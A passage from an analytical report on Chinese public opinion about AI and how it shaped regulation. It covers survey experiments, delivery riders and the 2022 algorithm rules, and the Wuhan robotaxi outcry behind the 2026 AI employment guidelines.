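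They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical options whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might choose between a national safety rule written by technology firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. Because the features are combined at random, if people choose proposals with a particular feature more often, that feature must be the reason.

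Proposals aimed at safety won roughly 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation 44 per cent, a gap of about 12 percentage points. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs. These figures imply that people chose safety about 60 per cent of the time when the aims differed. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much.

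| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preferred aim | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but not statistically clear | Government | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
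| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

China's position at the top of the first column means less than it seems to, because Chinese respondents gave higher ratings to every proposal in the experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to differences in how people use rating scales. Asking respondents to choose between two proposals avoids the problem, since everyone has to reject one. When they had to choose, Chinese respondents leaned only slightly towards safety. This result was statistically significant in the unweighted sample, but not when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population.

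Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that governments' AI policies don't match their citizens' preferences. The most popular combination (safety, government authority and international rules) resembles the European Union's approach, and the least popular resembles that of the United States. Because the survey came after these policies had taken shape, it can show whether policy matches public opinion but not whether opinion influenced policy.

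### Why Chinese respondents seem so unworried

The Chinese results are most puzzling on jobs. Researchers at University College London found that fewer than 10 per cent of Chinese respondents worried that AI would cause job losses. Yet in KPMG's survey, job loss was the top or joint top worry about AI in China. Qian cites a poll in which 95 per cent of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49 per cent believed it would replace jobs. Youth unemployment is close to 17 per cent. More than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023, and Qian says many of them were terrified of becoming obsolete.

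The contradiction may come partly from the wording of the questions. People can expect AI to replace jobs without fearing for their own, or fear for their own and still think AI is good for the country. A ranking of worries also doesn't show how many people are worried. If 9 per cent of people worry about jobs and 8 per cent about privacy, job loss ranks first even though 91 per cent don't worry about it.

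Sampling probably explains a little more. Online panels over-represent young, urban and educated people in poorer countries. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, respondents with high incomes, good education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than people with none of these advantages. An online sample of Chinese city-dwellers might therefore miss many of the people with the most to fear from AI. But Stanford HAI notes that the country differences in KPMG's survey held after controlling for age and education, and a sample would have to be extremely skewed to produce a gap of more than 40 points between China and the United States.

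A better explanation is that many Chinese people have seen technology improve their lives. China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of them by 2025. Mobile payments reached people who had never owned a bank card. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, against 56 per cent worldwide. KPMG found that 88 per cent of Chinese employees deliberately used AI at work, compared with 48 per cent of Americans. But use alone can't explain optimism. Russians and Americans are about equally likely to use AI every day, yet Russians are half as likely to be mainly concerned about it.

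The Chinese state also tells people to welcome AI. Schools teach that China suffered foreign humiliation because it missed the industrial revolution, and official language presents technical change as a tide that people must ride. These messages probably have some effect, especially on how people answer questions about whether AI is good for the nation, but their influence is limited. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 hit celebrating Windows 98, as a song about AI called "New Bot", and it flopped. Many people also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a phone or computer, despite official warnings about its security.

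Qian explains much of the apparent enthusiasm as fear. In the late 1990s the government closed or restructured much of state industry, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs. Many lost more than a wage, because the state work unit had also provided their housing, health care and children's schools. At the same time, private business was making parts of the south-east rich. Officials presented the change as inevitable, and people came to blame those who failed to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude the "last bus" mentality, a belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. People once saw that opportunity in English, then in coding, and now in AI.

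If Qian is right, a clerk who expects AI to take her job may buy a course, use AI every day and tell a pollster that it is beneficial. Qian's essay in Asterisk supports this argument with history, song lyrics and recent crazes, not with a survey designed to test it. Qian also accepts that some respondents are sincerely enthusiastic, particularly those who prospered in the 1990s. The argument fits the mix of heavy use, approval and anxiety in the data, but so does the simpler explanation that people like AI and have some worries about it. A survey could help distinguish between the two explanations by asking whether people would prefer AI to develop more slowly if nobody else could get ahead of them.

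People who believe nothing can stop AI are unlikely to demand a ban, but they may ask for training, benefits or protection from dismissal. A government that mistakes their enthusiasm for contentment could underestimate how angry they would be if it did not provide these.

### Testing whether people hide their views

Some Chinese respondents may also hide their real views (preference falsification), because they think it unwise to criticise a technology in the national plan or doubt that an online survey is anonymous. Researchers can estimate how many people hide a view with a list experiment.

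Suppose researchers want to know how many people trust the government to keep AI safe. They randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. The first group gets four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person reports only how many are true. The second group gets the same four plus "I trust the government to keep AI safe". If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second's is 2.7, the extra statement must account for the difference:

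2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6, or 60 per cent

If 85 per cent of a third group say yes when asked directly, about 25 per cent of people appear to be claiming trust they don't have. The protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one item, the margin of error on the 60 per cent is nearly nine points either way, compared with about two for a direct question to 1,000 people.

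In China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments indicated that only 50 to 70 per cent did. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) had earlier estimated that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

The Russian results are less clear. In early 2015, Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used lists to estimate that about 80 per cent of Russians supported Putin, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. When they repeated the work between late 2020 and mid-2022, the lists put his support 10 to 20 points lower than the polls did. But placebo lists, made up of statements that people had little reason to lie about, also gave figures that were too low. People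 may miss items when they count a longer list. Frye and colleagues judged that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated. The same error could have exaggerated the gaps in China.

These experiments measured support for a ruling party and a president, where an honest answer might seem dangerous. Saying that a chatbot gives bad advice is much less risky, so it would be wrong to subtract 25 points from every Chinese figure on AI. There seems to be no published list experiment on AI risk in either country, but the conjoint experiment gives a little indirect evidence. Each proposal in it combined three features, so no single choice revealed a person's view of any one of them. Chinese respondents still showed only a weak preference for safety, which suggests that caution in front of pollsters is not the main reason for their optimism.

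Chinese respondents are most likely to falsify their answers when a question about AI asks them to judge the state, such as whether current safeguards are adequate or whether the police should use facial recognition. Asking whether AI saves time is fairly harmless. But answers to the political questions would best show whether Chinese people want their government to change its policy.

### Worry is not the same as salience

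Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey of worry wouldn't measure salience, and most of the questions described so far cover only AI. The Russian and American answers about "very high" risks, for instance, show how serious people think a danger is, but not how much thought they give it.

Pollsters can better measure how much an issue matters to people by asking them to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list of options, or by asking voters which issue decided their vote. In an authoritarian state, people's actions may be more informative than their answers to a poll. Someone who files a complaint, joins a strike or spends a week's wages on a course shows that they care enough about a problem to act on it, but they don't necessarily want a new rule.

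National averages can also hide the people whose worries matter most to officials. A representative sample of 2,000 Chinese adults would include about nine people from an occupation of five million workers. If all nine feared for their livelihoods, the national figure would barely change, even if thousands of their colleagues in one city were ready to strike.

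## China: delivery riders and the rules on recommendation algorithms

In September 2020 a Chinese magazine showed how software was pushing food-delivery riders to break traffic laws. Eighteen months later, China had a national rule to protect workers managed by algorithms. The AI risk in this case was accidents and exploitation at work. Public anger probably contributed to the rule, but the rule is only one article of a regulation that the authorities were already preparing to control information online.

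### The magazine investigation

By 2020 about six million riders delivered food in Chinese cities, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 per cent of the market. Both used machine learning to assign orders, choose routes, set deadlines and calculate pay, as Sheehan (2024) explains in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*.

The magazine Renwu ("People") spent six months investigating these systems and published its findings on 8 September 2020. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020) translates the article into English and adds commentary. A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that riders had up to 60 minutes for a three-kilometre delivery in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Late riders lost pay, and a part-time rider who was one minute late lost half the fee. Many riders kept up by speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic.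 One rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver. The navigation software sometimes gave riders walking directions, which can run against traffic. It sent one man the wrong way up a road for nearly two kilometres.

The article relied heavily on sociologists. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had studied riders since 2017 and had been in contact with nearly a hundred of them. She called their rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm", their own way of coping with the deadlines. The companies used riders' data to refine their systems, so when riders took shortcuts to meet one deadline, a shorter one could look achievable. Zheng Guanghuai's team in Wuhan found that few riders still earned 10,000 yuan a month once the platforms ended their start-up subsidies and more people took up the work. With more riders available,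 those who refused dangerous orders were easy to replace.

Renwu also gave accident figures, which The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* repeats. In Shanghai, traffic accidents killed or injured a delivery rider every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, 196 accidents killed or injured 155 people in the first seven months of 2018. These figures can't show whether each trip had become more dangerous, because they don't include the number of deliveries. Sun nevertheless thought shorter deadlines were the main cause of the rise in accidents.

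### Public anger and the companies' first responses

The article spread quickly, and the original link drew 3.16 million views on the social media site Weibo alone. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. According to 21st Century's *Lightening the load* (2020), this caused a bigger controversy because it seemed to make customers responsible for riders' safety. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility and longer deadlines in bad weather. Riders pointed out that the company had not fixed other faults, such as impossible routes.

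State media joined the criticism. A leading television anchor said the platforms should treat riders as "people, not machines" and called for more government oversight. Less than three weeks after the investigation appeared, the state-run Global Times published *Food delivery riders risk their lives for our freedom* (Xu, 2020). Renwu belongs to a state-owned publisher, but that did not guarantee it the freedom to publish such an investigation. In March 2020 censors had deleted its interview with a Wuhan doctor who had shared early information about COVID-19.

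### What regulators were already planning

By then, the Communist Party had been worried about news recommendation algorithms for almost four years. In 2016, the most popular news app in China was Toutiao, whose software chose stories to suit each reader. That December, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not promote particular values. Within weeks, the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal saying that algorithms made editors more necessary. It attacked such apps again in three articles on consecutive days in September 2017. In April 2018, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

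With human editors, the Party could always hold someone responsible for giving a story prominence. Sheehan argues that the loss of this control was the main reason for the later regulation. The CAC had a technical committee working on recommendation algorithms from 2019, and in December that year, before the Renwu article, it issued broad content rules that required platforms to promote approved material. In December 2020, three months after the article, the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the internet issues that needed new law. The CAC had been working towards such rules since before the outcry over the riders, so the timing is not enough to show that the listing was a response to it.

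Regulators would therefore very likely have adopted rules on recommendation algorithms even if Renwu had never investigated the riders. Those rules would have covered news feeds and lists of popular searches, but regulators would have had no obvious reason to include riders' pay.

### The article on workers

The government first addressed riders' working conditions through guidance, which is weaker than binding regulation. On 7 July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month, seven agencies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set deadlines and adopt a "moderate algorithm" instead. Separate guidance from eight departments recognised a category of worker between employees and the self-employed. Xinhua (2021) reported that companies managing such workers should sign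 written agreements with them, even without a full employment relationship.

On 27 August the CAC published its draft regulation on recommendation algorithms. The draft already contained the worker clause as Article 17 (DigiChina translation, 2021), so the outcry did not produce the clause through the public comment period, which had not yet begun. One passage in Sheehan's paper seems to place the clause among changes made after the draft, although he dates it correctly elsewhere.

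The clause became Article 20 of the final provisions, which took effect on 1 March 2022. In the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), it requires companies whose algorithms dispatch work to protect workers' lawful rights, including pay, rest and holidays. They must also "establish and perfect" the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay and set working time and rewards. The final text is slightly more specific than the draft, which mentioned workers' rights only in general terms. Members of the public may have asked for the added detail, but ministries also reviewed the draft and could have requested it.

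Article 20 sets no minimum delivery time, maximum working day or rate of pay. The provisions also set no fine for breaching it, so officials have to find a penalty in some other law. By contrast, a platform that doesn't let users switch off recommendations can be fined up to 100,000 yuan under the provisions themselves.

### How ideas become Chinese AI rules

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes Chinese policymaking as a funnel with four layers. Events in the economy and society create a problem, such as delivery riders dying as they rush to meet deadlines. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities affect how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then debate what to do, and ministries turn some of their proposals into rules. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the general direction but doesn't appear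 to write specific AI rules himself.

The CAC knows how to control online content but has less expertise in AI and labour, so it depends on outsiders. It may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to draft passages. A bureau inside the CAC prepares the text and circulates it to other bureaus, then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes it for comment and sends a revised version to the ministries again. Scholars, companies and rival ministries therefore have several chances to get their ideas into the text.

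Companies can use the same route to weaken or redirect a rule. In May 2020 the technology company Tencent published a report proposing the term "deep synthesis" for AI-generated media, instead of "deepfakes". The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before, but the CAC used it in the title of a draft regulation in January 2022. Sheehan could not establish how it reached the drafters. The term may have partly backfired on Tencent, because it covers much more than faked videos, and so did the regulation.

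Sheehan's evidence for the origins of the recommendation rules also varies in strength.

| Part of the 2022 rules | Probable origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control of what platforms display | Party concern about news apps | Published articles, penalties and earlier rules |
| Protection for workers | The outcry over riders | What drafting advisers told Sheehan |
| Ban on monopolistic conduct | The market regulator | Inference from its joining the agencies in charge |
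| Public register of algorithms | A Chinese legal scholar's proposal, or New York City's directory of algorithms | Similarity between the ideas, and one expert's mention of New York during consultations |

The advisers named the Renwu article about delivery riders and the outcry that followed as the reason for including worker protections. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the order of events, but it is still testimony, and no published drafting record confirms it. The advisers may also have favored this explanation because they liked the idea that the regulator listens to the public.

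### What happened to riders

The companies changed their algorithms. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that this had become a top priority. Meituan claimed in its filing with the algorithm register that its system made four estimates of the delivery time and gave riders the longest, though even that may still be too short.

Later evidence suggests riders' conditions remained poor. A 2023 survey cited by The Next Web found that about half of riders earned between 4,000 and 5,999 yuan a month, and only 7 per cent earned more than 8,000. In September 2024 a rider in Hangzhou collapsed and died after working 18-hour days. The Next Web says platforms implemented the 2021 guidance only narrowly and that delivery times kept shrinking, but it gives no figures for the later deadlines. The accident statistics it cites are from 2017 and 2018, so they cannot show whether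 the work became safer after the rules.

The authorities and the companies began making more specific changes in late 2024. That December, Meituan and Ele.me introduced tools to stop riders from working excessively long shifts. Meituan also promised to replace fines for late delivery with a points system by the end of 2025, and had already done so for some riders in 80 cities, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). If points affect which orders riders receive or how much they earn, they may still have a reason to speed.

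A national campaign against algorithm abuses also covered platform workers. In Fujian province, officials treated harm to these workers as a priority problem and brought Meituan and riders together for talks, according to the Fujian Administration for Market Regulation's *Opinion on Proposal No. 3021* (2026).

The official trade unions, which the Party controls, began negotiating with platforms over their algorithms in 2025. By mid-September, seven of 15 large platforms had signed agreements, People's Daily reported. Several promised pay at or above the local hourly minimum wage, allowances for bad weather and a gradual end to deductions for lateness. Before signing its agreement, Ele.me collected almost 10,000 suggestions and sorted them into 217 issues. It said it had worked out solutions to 72, according to Huanqiu's report on the Ele.me agreement (2025). Riders thus gained a way to raise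 detailed complaints, but they could not choose an independent union to represent them.

In April 2026 the Party and the State Council published guidelines on workers in new forms of employment. Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights, interests in new occupations* (2026) says they urge platforms to pay reasonable wages and call for stronger governance of algorithms. The Next Web describes much firmer requirements, including a limit on working hours after which the app must stop sending orders, but notes that it remains unclear how they will be enforced. The guidelines also have a political purpose. In Sinocism's translation (2026), their goals for 2027 include better protection of workers' rights and Party organisations throughout these occupations.

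Insurance has improved more measurably. Xinhua reported in May 2026 that a work-injury insurance scheme had enrolled more than 27 million people in 17 provinces, and that the government would extend it nationwide that year. The scheme covers drivers and couriers as well as food-delivery riders. It compensates people after an accident but does not change the deadlines that may have caused it.

### Why the authorities listened

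This complaint was unusually easy for the Chinese leadership to accept. The article mostly criticised two private companies, though it also described police fining riders for offences that delivery deadlines encouraged. The state could therefore respond by regulating the companies, without admitting much fault of its own.

The timing also helped. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a finance company linked to Alibaba, after a defiant speech by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. On 10 November they published antitrust guidelines aimed at large technology companies, including Meituan. Xi was also promoting "common prosperity", a drive to reduce inequality that contributed to the campaign against the platforms. A story about poor migrants working for rich technology companies fitted that message well. A similar exposé in 2016, when officials were celebrating technology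 entrepreneurs, might have achieved less.

Most people who responded to the article were readers and customers. They expressed their anger online, where the CAC could monitor and censor it, and had no plan to stop work or gather in the streets. By contrast, when riders went on strike, police often detained the leaders. Chuang cites a count by China Labour Bulletin, a monitoring group, of ten reported strikes by food-delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser soon afterwards. As in the research on censorship and county governments, officials made concessions on the grievance while suppressing collective action.

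### Whether public opinion caused the change

Public anger came almost a year before the worker clause. No survey measured how widespread it was, and Weibo view counts don't show how many readers wanted a new rule. But the anger was visible enough for two large companies to change their apps within days.

Policymakers also knew about the debate. On the day regulators published the antitrust guidelines, the CAC warned companies in a post against turning people into "prisoners to algorithms", a phrase that closely resembled the title of Renwu's article. The post was about consumers, so it is better evidence that the regulator had noticed the debate than that it had decided to help riders. The advisers' testimony is the main evidence that the drafters acted on the outcry.

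Other pressures could also have produced the clause. Strikes were increasing, and the campaign against the platforms would have continued without the article. The State Council had told platforms to improve their algorithms seven weeks before the CAC published its draft, so the drafters may partly have been following instructions from above. Those instructions may have been a response to the outcry too, but the advisers' testimony covers only the CAC regulation.

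None of these pressures fully explains why the clause appeared in this regulation. The labour ministry could have dealt with riders in its own rules, and the CAC's main job was to control online content, so the CAC advisers' explanation that the outcry brought the issue into the drafting is credible. Public opinion probably influenced the text of the 2022 provisions, although the campaign against the platforms made it much easier for officials to respond. Public opinion's effect on riders' working lives is much less certain, because the clause was vague and the more specific promises on fines and working hours came only years later, after further official pressure.

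## China: robotaxis, fear of job loss and the employment guidelines of 2026

China's delivery riders objected to how software managed their work. In the summer of 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan, a city of 14 million people in central China, faced a different AI risk, losing their jobs to robotaxis. The Chinese government had said little about this risk, but in October 2026 it published national guidelines on AI and employment. Several people who advise on AI policy in China say that the anger in Wuhan helped change official thinking. The government also had other reasons to worry about job loss, and most of the guidelines' provisions for employers are voluntary.

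### A taxi company's letter

The technology company Baidu runs driverless taxis under the name Apollo Go, or "Radish Run" in Chinese. By mid-2024 it had more than 500 in Wuhan and planned to add 1,000 by the end of the year. The robotaxis were still few compared with the estimated 24,000 drivers of the city's ordinary taxis, but they were cheap. Bloomberg's reporters paid about 14 yuan for a ride of almost ten kilometres, after a discount of nearly 26 yuan, according to Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024). A comparable premium ride with Didi, a ride-hailing company, cost about three times as much.

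In late June a Wuhan taxi company published a letter about falling incomes. Most of it concerned ride-hailing apps, which had been taking customers from taxis for years, but the online debate was about the part on robotaxis, as Sheehan explains in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026). The letter accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese expression for taking away someone's living. The company also wanted more restrictions on where driverless cars could operate. A couple of weeks later, a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt. People disagreed about the accident, but the argument over rice bowls became a top trending topic on Chinese social media.

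A taxi company has a commercial interest in restricting a cheaper competitor, so its letter is not evidence of public opinion. The online reaction is better evidence, although people had different complaints. Some residents were annoyed that the slow, cautious cars held up traffic, and called them "silly radishes". Several drivers told Bloomberg they were not worried, at least while there were so few robotaxis.

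There is only weak evidence for the reported pause in new robotaxi permits, which would have been a clear response by regulators to the outcry. Bloomberg's article of 1 August 2024 does not mention a pause, and in the same week the authorities in Hengqin, an island in southern China, opened all public roads there to self-driving car tests. A pause could have come later, but Sheehan's account, written almost two years afterwards, does not mention one either.

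### The permit freeze of 2026

Regulators did freeze permits in 2026, after a technical failure. On 31 March, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's roads with passengers inside. The police suspected a system malfunction and reported no injuries, according to *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026). The industry ministry and other agencies then suspended new licences for "level four" vehicles, which drive themselves under certain conditions. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that companies could not expand or begin new tests, and that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. The freeze also affected Pony AI and WeRide, competitors whose cars had not stalled.

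Safety concerns are a simpler explanation for the freeze than a late response to the anger of 2024, although the freeze did protect taxi drivers from more competition. Regulators acted within weeks of a visible failure and chose safety reviews as the remedy. If they had wanted to protect drivers' incomes, they would more likely have limited the number of robotaxis or kept them out of busy districts, as the taxi company had asked. They could also see without public pressure that 100 stationary cars were a problem, though public annoyance may have added some urgency.

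Regulators stopped the whole robotaxi industry from expanding because of a fault that injured nobody. The government acted much more slowly on jobs and relied mainly on persuasion.

### How job loss entered policy

Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders were slow to worry about AI's effect on jobs because of the economic change they had lived through. Senior officials are about 60 on average, and between 1980 and 2020 they saw output per person grow 25-fold while old industries shrank and tens of millions of people changed jobs. They probably concluded that most displaced workers would eventually be better off as long as the economy kept growing.

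Official documents suggest that the outcry in Wuhan did not immediately change this view. About two months later, in September 2024, a government-backed committee published the first AI Safety and Governance Framework. On employment, it mentioned only that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment". The second version, a year later, predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour.

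The State Council had already released its "AI Plus" plan on 26 August 2025. The plan promotes AI in almost every industry up to 2035, but in one clause the council tells officials to strengthen "employment risk assessments", direct innovation towards areas likely to create jobs, and reduce the impact on employment. A couple of months later, a standards body finalised a voluntary national standard with general guidance on making such assessments for generative AI. Hunan province repeated the call for assessments in its own plan that October, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*.

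On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry promised a separate document on AI and employment, according to *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (People's Daily Online, 2026). In March the new Five-Year Plan committed the government to dealing with the effects of new technologies such as AI on employment. The same sentence mentioned changes in the "external environment", an official phrase that covers trade disputes.

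The State Council followed in June with a five-year employment plan that provides for surveys of AI's effects and continuous tracking of the jobs it creates and replaces. VnEconomy's *China Builds a Mechanism to Assess AI's Impact on the Job Market* notes that, unlike the previous plan, this one sets no target for new urban jobs. Officials also plan to track the labour market through data on industrial electricity use, social insurance and mobile payments. The employment plan treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a "bottom line". It also calls for economic development to be "employment-friendly", a phrase that reappeared in the title of the October guidelines.

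### What the October guidelines require

The General Office of the State Council issued the guidelines on 16 October 2026 and published them a week later. They contain 18 tasks in six areas, which the Global Times lists as creating jobs through AI, making its adoption easier on workers, training, employment services, labour rights and social security, and monitoring risks. In Chinese the document is called "opinions", a type of policy paper that mainly directs lower levels of government. Companies must follow it only where a current or future law or regulation requires them to.

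Press reports disagree about what the guidelines require of companies. Pravda.Ru's *China integrates job loss risk assessment into mandatory licensing* says advance notice to workers is mandatory. The summary at the top of NDTV Profit's *Layoffs To Labour Rights* says companies "must" give notice, but the article itself says the government encourages them to. *AI Is Snatching Rice Bowls!*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, describes a "buffer period" before job losses as both required and encouraged.

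In the Chinese wording, which the technology site IT Home (2026) quotes at length, the State Council "encourages" (*guli*) companies to explore setting up an unemployment buffer period and, when they introduce AI on a large scale, to tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. Because "encourages" applies to the whole sentence, all of these measures are voluntary. "Explore" weakens the request further, since a company could consider a buffer period, reject it and still claim to have followed the guidelines. Infobae's *China Urges Caution in Replacing Workers with AI* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, likewise found no general obligations or deadlines for companies.

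| Measure | Who should act | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer period before job losses | Companies | Encouraged |
| Advance notice and help with changing jobs | Companies | Encouraged |
| Respect for pay, rest, leave and safety | Companies | Largely existing legal duties |
| Caution with AI in labour-intensive industries | Mainly officials | Instruction without fixed limits |
| Job-risk assessments for some AI projects | Officials, perhaps with companies | Called for, with no stated penalty |
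| Surveys, early warning and emergency plans | Officials | Instruction |

The risk assessments could become the strongest of these measures. According to *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026), they apply to AI projects that may significantly affect jobs in areas with market-access requirements. Businesses in those areas need official permission to operate, so officials could in principle delay a project that threatened many jobs. But an office that replaces its clerks with a chatbot would probably not need permission. Pravda.Ru calls the assessment a mandatory criterion for approval. Rai reports only that the government calls for assessments and expects departments to coordinate support for displaced workers, so officials could do both and still approve the project.

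The duties are more definite for officials, who must add AI to the existing system for preventing mass unemployment, prepare emergency plans and work together on "labour-relations risks" connected with AI, a term broad enough to include strikes and other collective disputes. They must also carry out special surveys and set up new research centres on AI and employment. These measures would help the government notice trouble early, even if they did little to prevent job losses.

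Voluntary measures in China sometimes become compulsory. Sheehan gives the example of the labelling requirement for AI-generated content, which first appeared in the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. Officials barely enforced it at first, then made it more precise in a series of rules and technical standards until 2025. Employment assessments may develop the same way. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit told Lianhe Zaobao, in *China Strengthens Early Warning of AI Job Replacement*, that he did not rule out future guidance on corporate layoffs.

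Generous support for people who lose their jobs is less likely. In a 2021 speech Xi Jinping warned against "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", and he returned to the theme in a party journal the next year. The guidelines provide for retraining, unemployment insurance for those eligible and better social security for people in flexible work, but much of this extends existing programmes. They also include a vaguer task, to adjust the distribution of income so that workers share the gains from AI. This would matter more if the government carried it out.

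### Rulings against replacing workers with AI

Labour law gives firmer protection to workers with employment contracts. Before the guidelines appeared, Beijing's labour bureau publicised an arbitration case in which an employer had dismissed someone because AI could do the job. The employer relied on a provision that allows dismissal after a material change in the "objective circumstances" on which the contract was based.

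The state news agency Xinhua explained in a commentary quoted by Sheehan that such a change must be unforeseeable and outside the control of employer and worker. A flood that destroyed a factory might qualify. A company that decides to adopt AI controls the timing and can foresee the consequences. The arbitrator therefore found that the provision did not apply and that the dismissal broke the Labour Contract Law. Xinhua approved, arguing that companies should not pass the normal risks of new technology on to their workers.

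The Hangzhou court reached a similar result in April 2026 in the case of Zhou, the tech worker who had refused a pay cut. Neither decision binds other courts or arbitrators, so iXBT, a Russian technology site, overstated the force of a Chinese ruling against an AI dismissal, probably the one in Zhou's case, when it later described the ruling as a precedent.

These rulings do not stop AI from reducing employment. A company can still leave posts empty when people retire, or hire fewer graduates. The Labour Contract Law also allows mass redundancies after major technological innovation, under a separate procedure. The rulings would not help a self-employed driver who loses passengers to a robotaxi company, because the company never employed him. Sheehan suspects that the authorities see the rulings as a way to slow the transition and gain time. He doubted at first that workers could use the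 law effectively, but a friend told him that such claims are common and often succeed.

### Reporting anxiety and calming it

State media have treated fear of AI both as a real problem that the government should address and as a mistake that the public should correct. On 27 January 2026, when the labour ministry promised its document, the Hong Kong site HK01 reported that a commentary in Workers' Daily, the official trade unions' newspaper, had called the fear of replacement a "misreading". The newspaper gave the example of nurses who had become service robot operators. It also cited a World Economic Forum forecast that the world would lose 92 million jobs by 2030 but gain 170 million.

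In March People's Daily published a commentary on why AI was not stealing people's rice bowls, the same expression the Wuhan taxi company had used. It presented "lifelong learning" and other education policies from the Five-Year Plan as a safety net for workers. Sheehan points out that none of these policies redistributed money. Another commentary that spring, on the Huanqiu website, acknowledged that anxiety was inevitable, then turned to new opportunities, reporting 3.5 vacancies for every qualified AI specialist. Those vacancies are more encouraging for engineering students than for taxi drivers in their fifties.

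Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, was more open about the problem. Its article on the craze for the AI agent OpenClaw was titled "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". It described the craze as a sign of a widespread fear of being left behind, so officials who read it would learn that the anxiety was real. The article also told companies not to exaggerate what AI can do and asked online platforms to stop promoting the idea that people who don't use AI will fall behind.

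Specialists also use official newspapers to address policymakers. Gong Piming, a researcher at a government institute, warned in Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, that labour law was changing more slowly than technology and left gaps in workers' protection. He also raised concerns about longer working hours and unfair evaluations under algorithmic management. State media also send officials confidential reports, so published articles show only part of what leaders learn about public anxiety.

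Opinion guidance also makes the policy's effect harder to judge. If surveys in 2027 show less fear of job loss, the cause could be the guidelines or months of optimistic commentary.

### Whether Wuhan changed official thinking

Sheehan's main evidence comes from several influential members of China's AI policy community, who told him independently and at different times that the Wuhan outcry had made officials take job loss, and the public's fear of it, more seriously. He is fairly confident that the incident contributed significantly. As with the delivery riders, this is direct testimony about cause and effect. But the insiders may have repeated a story already circulating among policy advisers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

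He also asked about a dozen Chinese policy advisers to rank seven AI risks by how much each would worry them over the next ten years. In early 2024, before the Wuhan letter, they ranked the impact on jobs sixth. In early 2026 it came second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific". The participants were not a random sample, may not have been the same people both times, and may not have given their real views. With so few participants, two or three changes of mind could reorder risks that had similar scores, but would not easily explain the wide gap below second place in 2026. The advisers he consulted therefore probably did become more worried about jobs, though the rankings cannot show why.

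Sheehan is puzzled that a short social media controversy could have had such an effect. One explanation is a "strike" that someone described to him, in which taxi drivers repeatedly ordered robotaxis and cancelled at the last minute until the system stopped working. He found no record of it online. It may have been a rumour or a misunderstanding, or censors may have removed the evidence, although he notes that they are rarely this thorough.

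A strike would be consistent with the experiments in which Chinese county officials replied more often to people who threatened collective action. But Sheehan believes the story partly because the official reaction seems too large to explain without a strike, and that reasoning works only if the events in Wuhan caused the reaction. Until someone documents the strike, online anger is the only established form of public pressure in this case.

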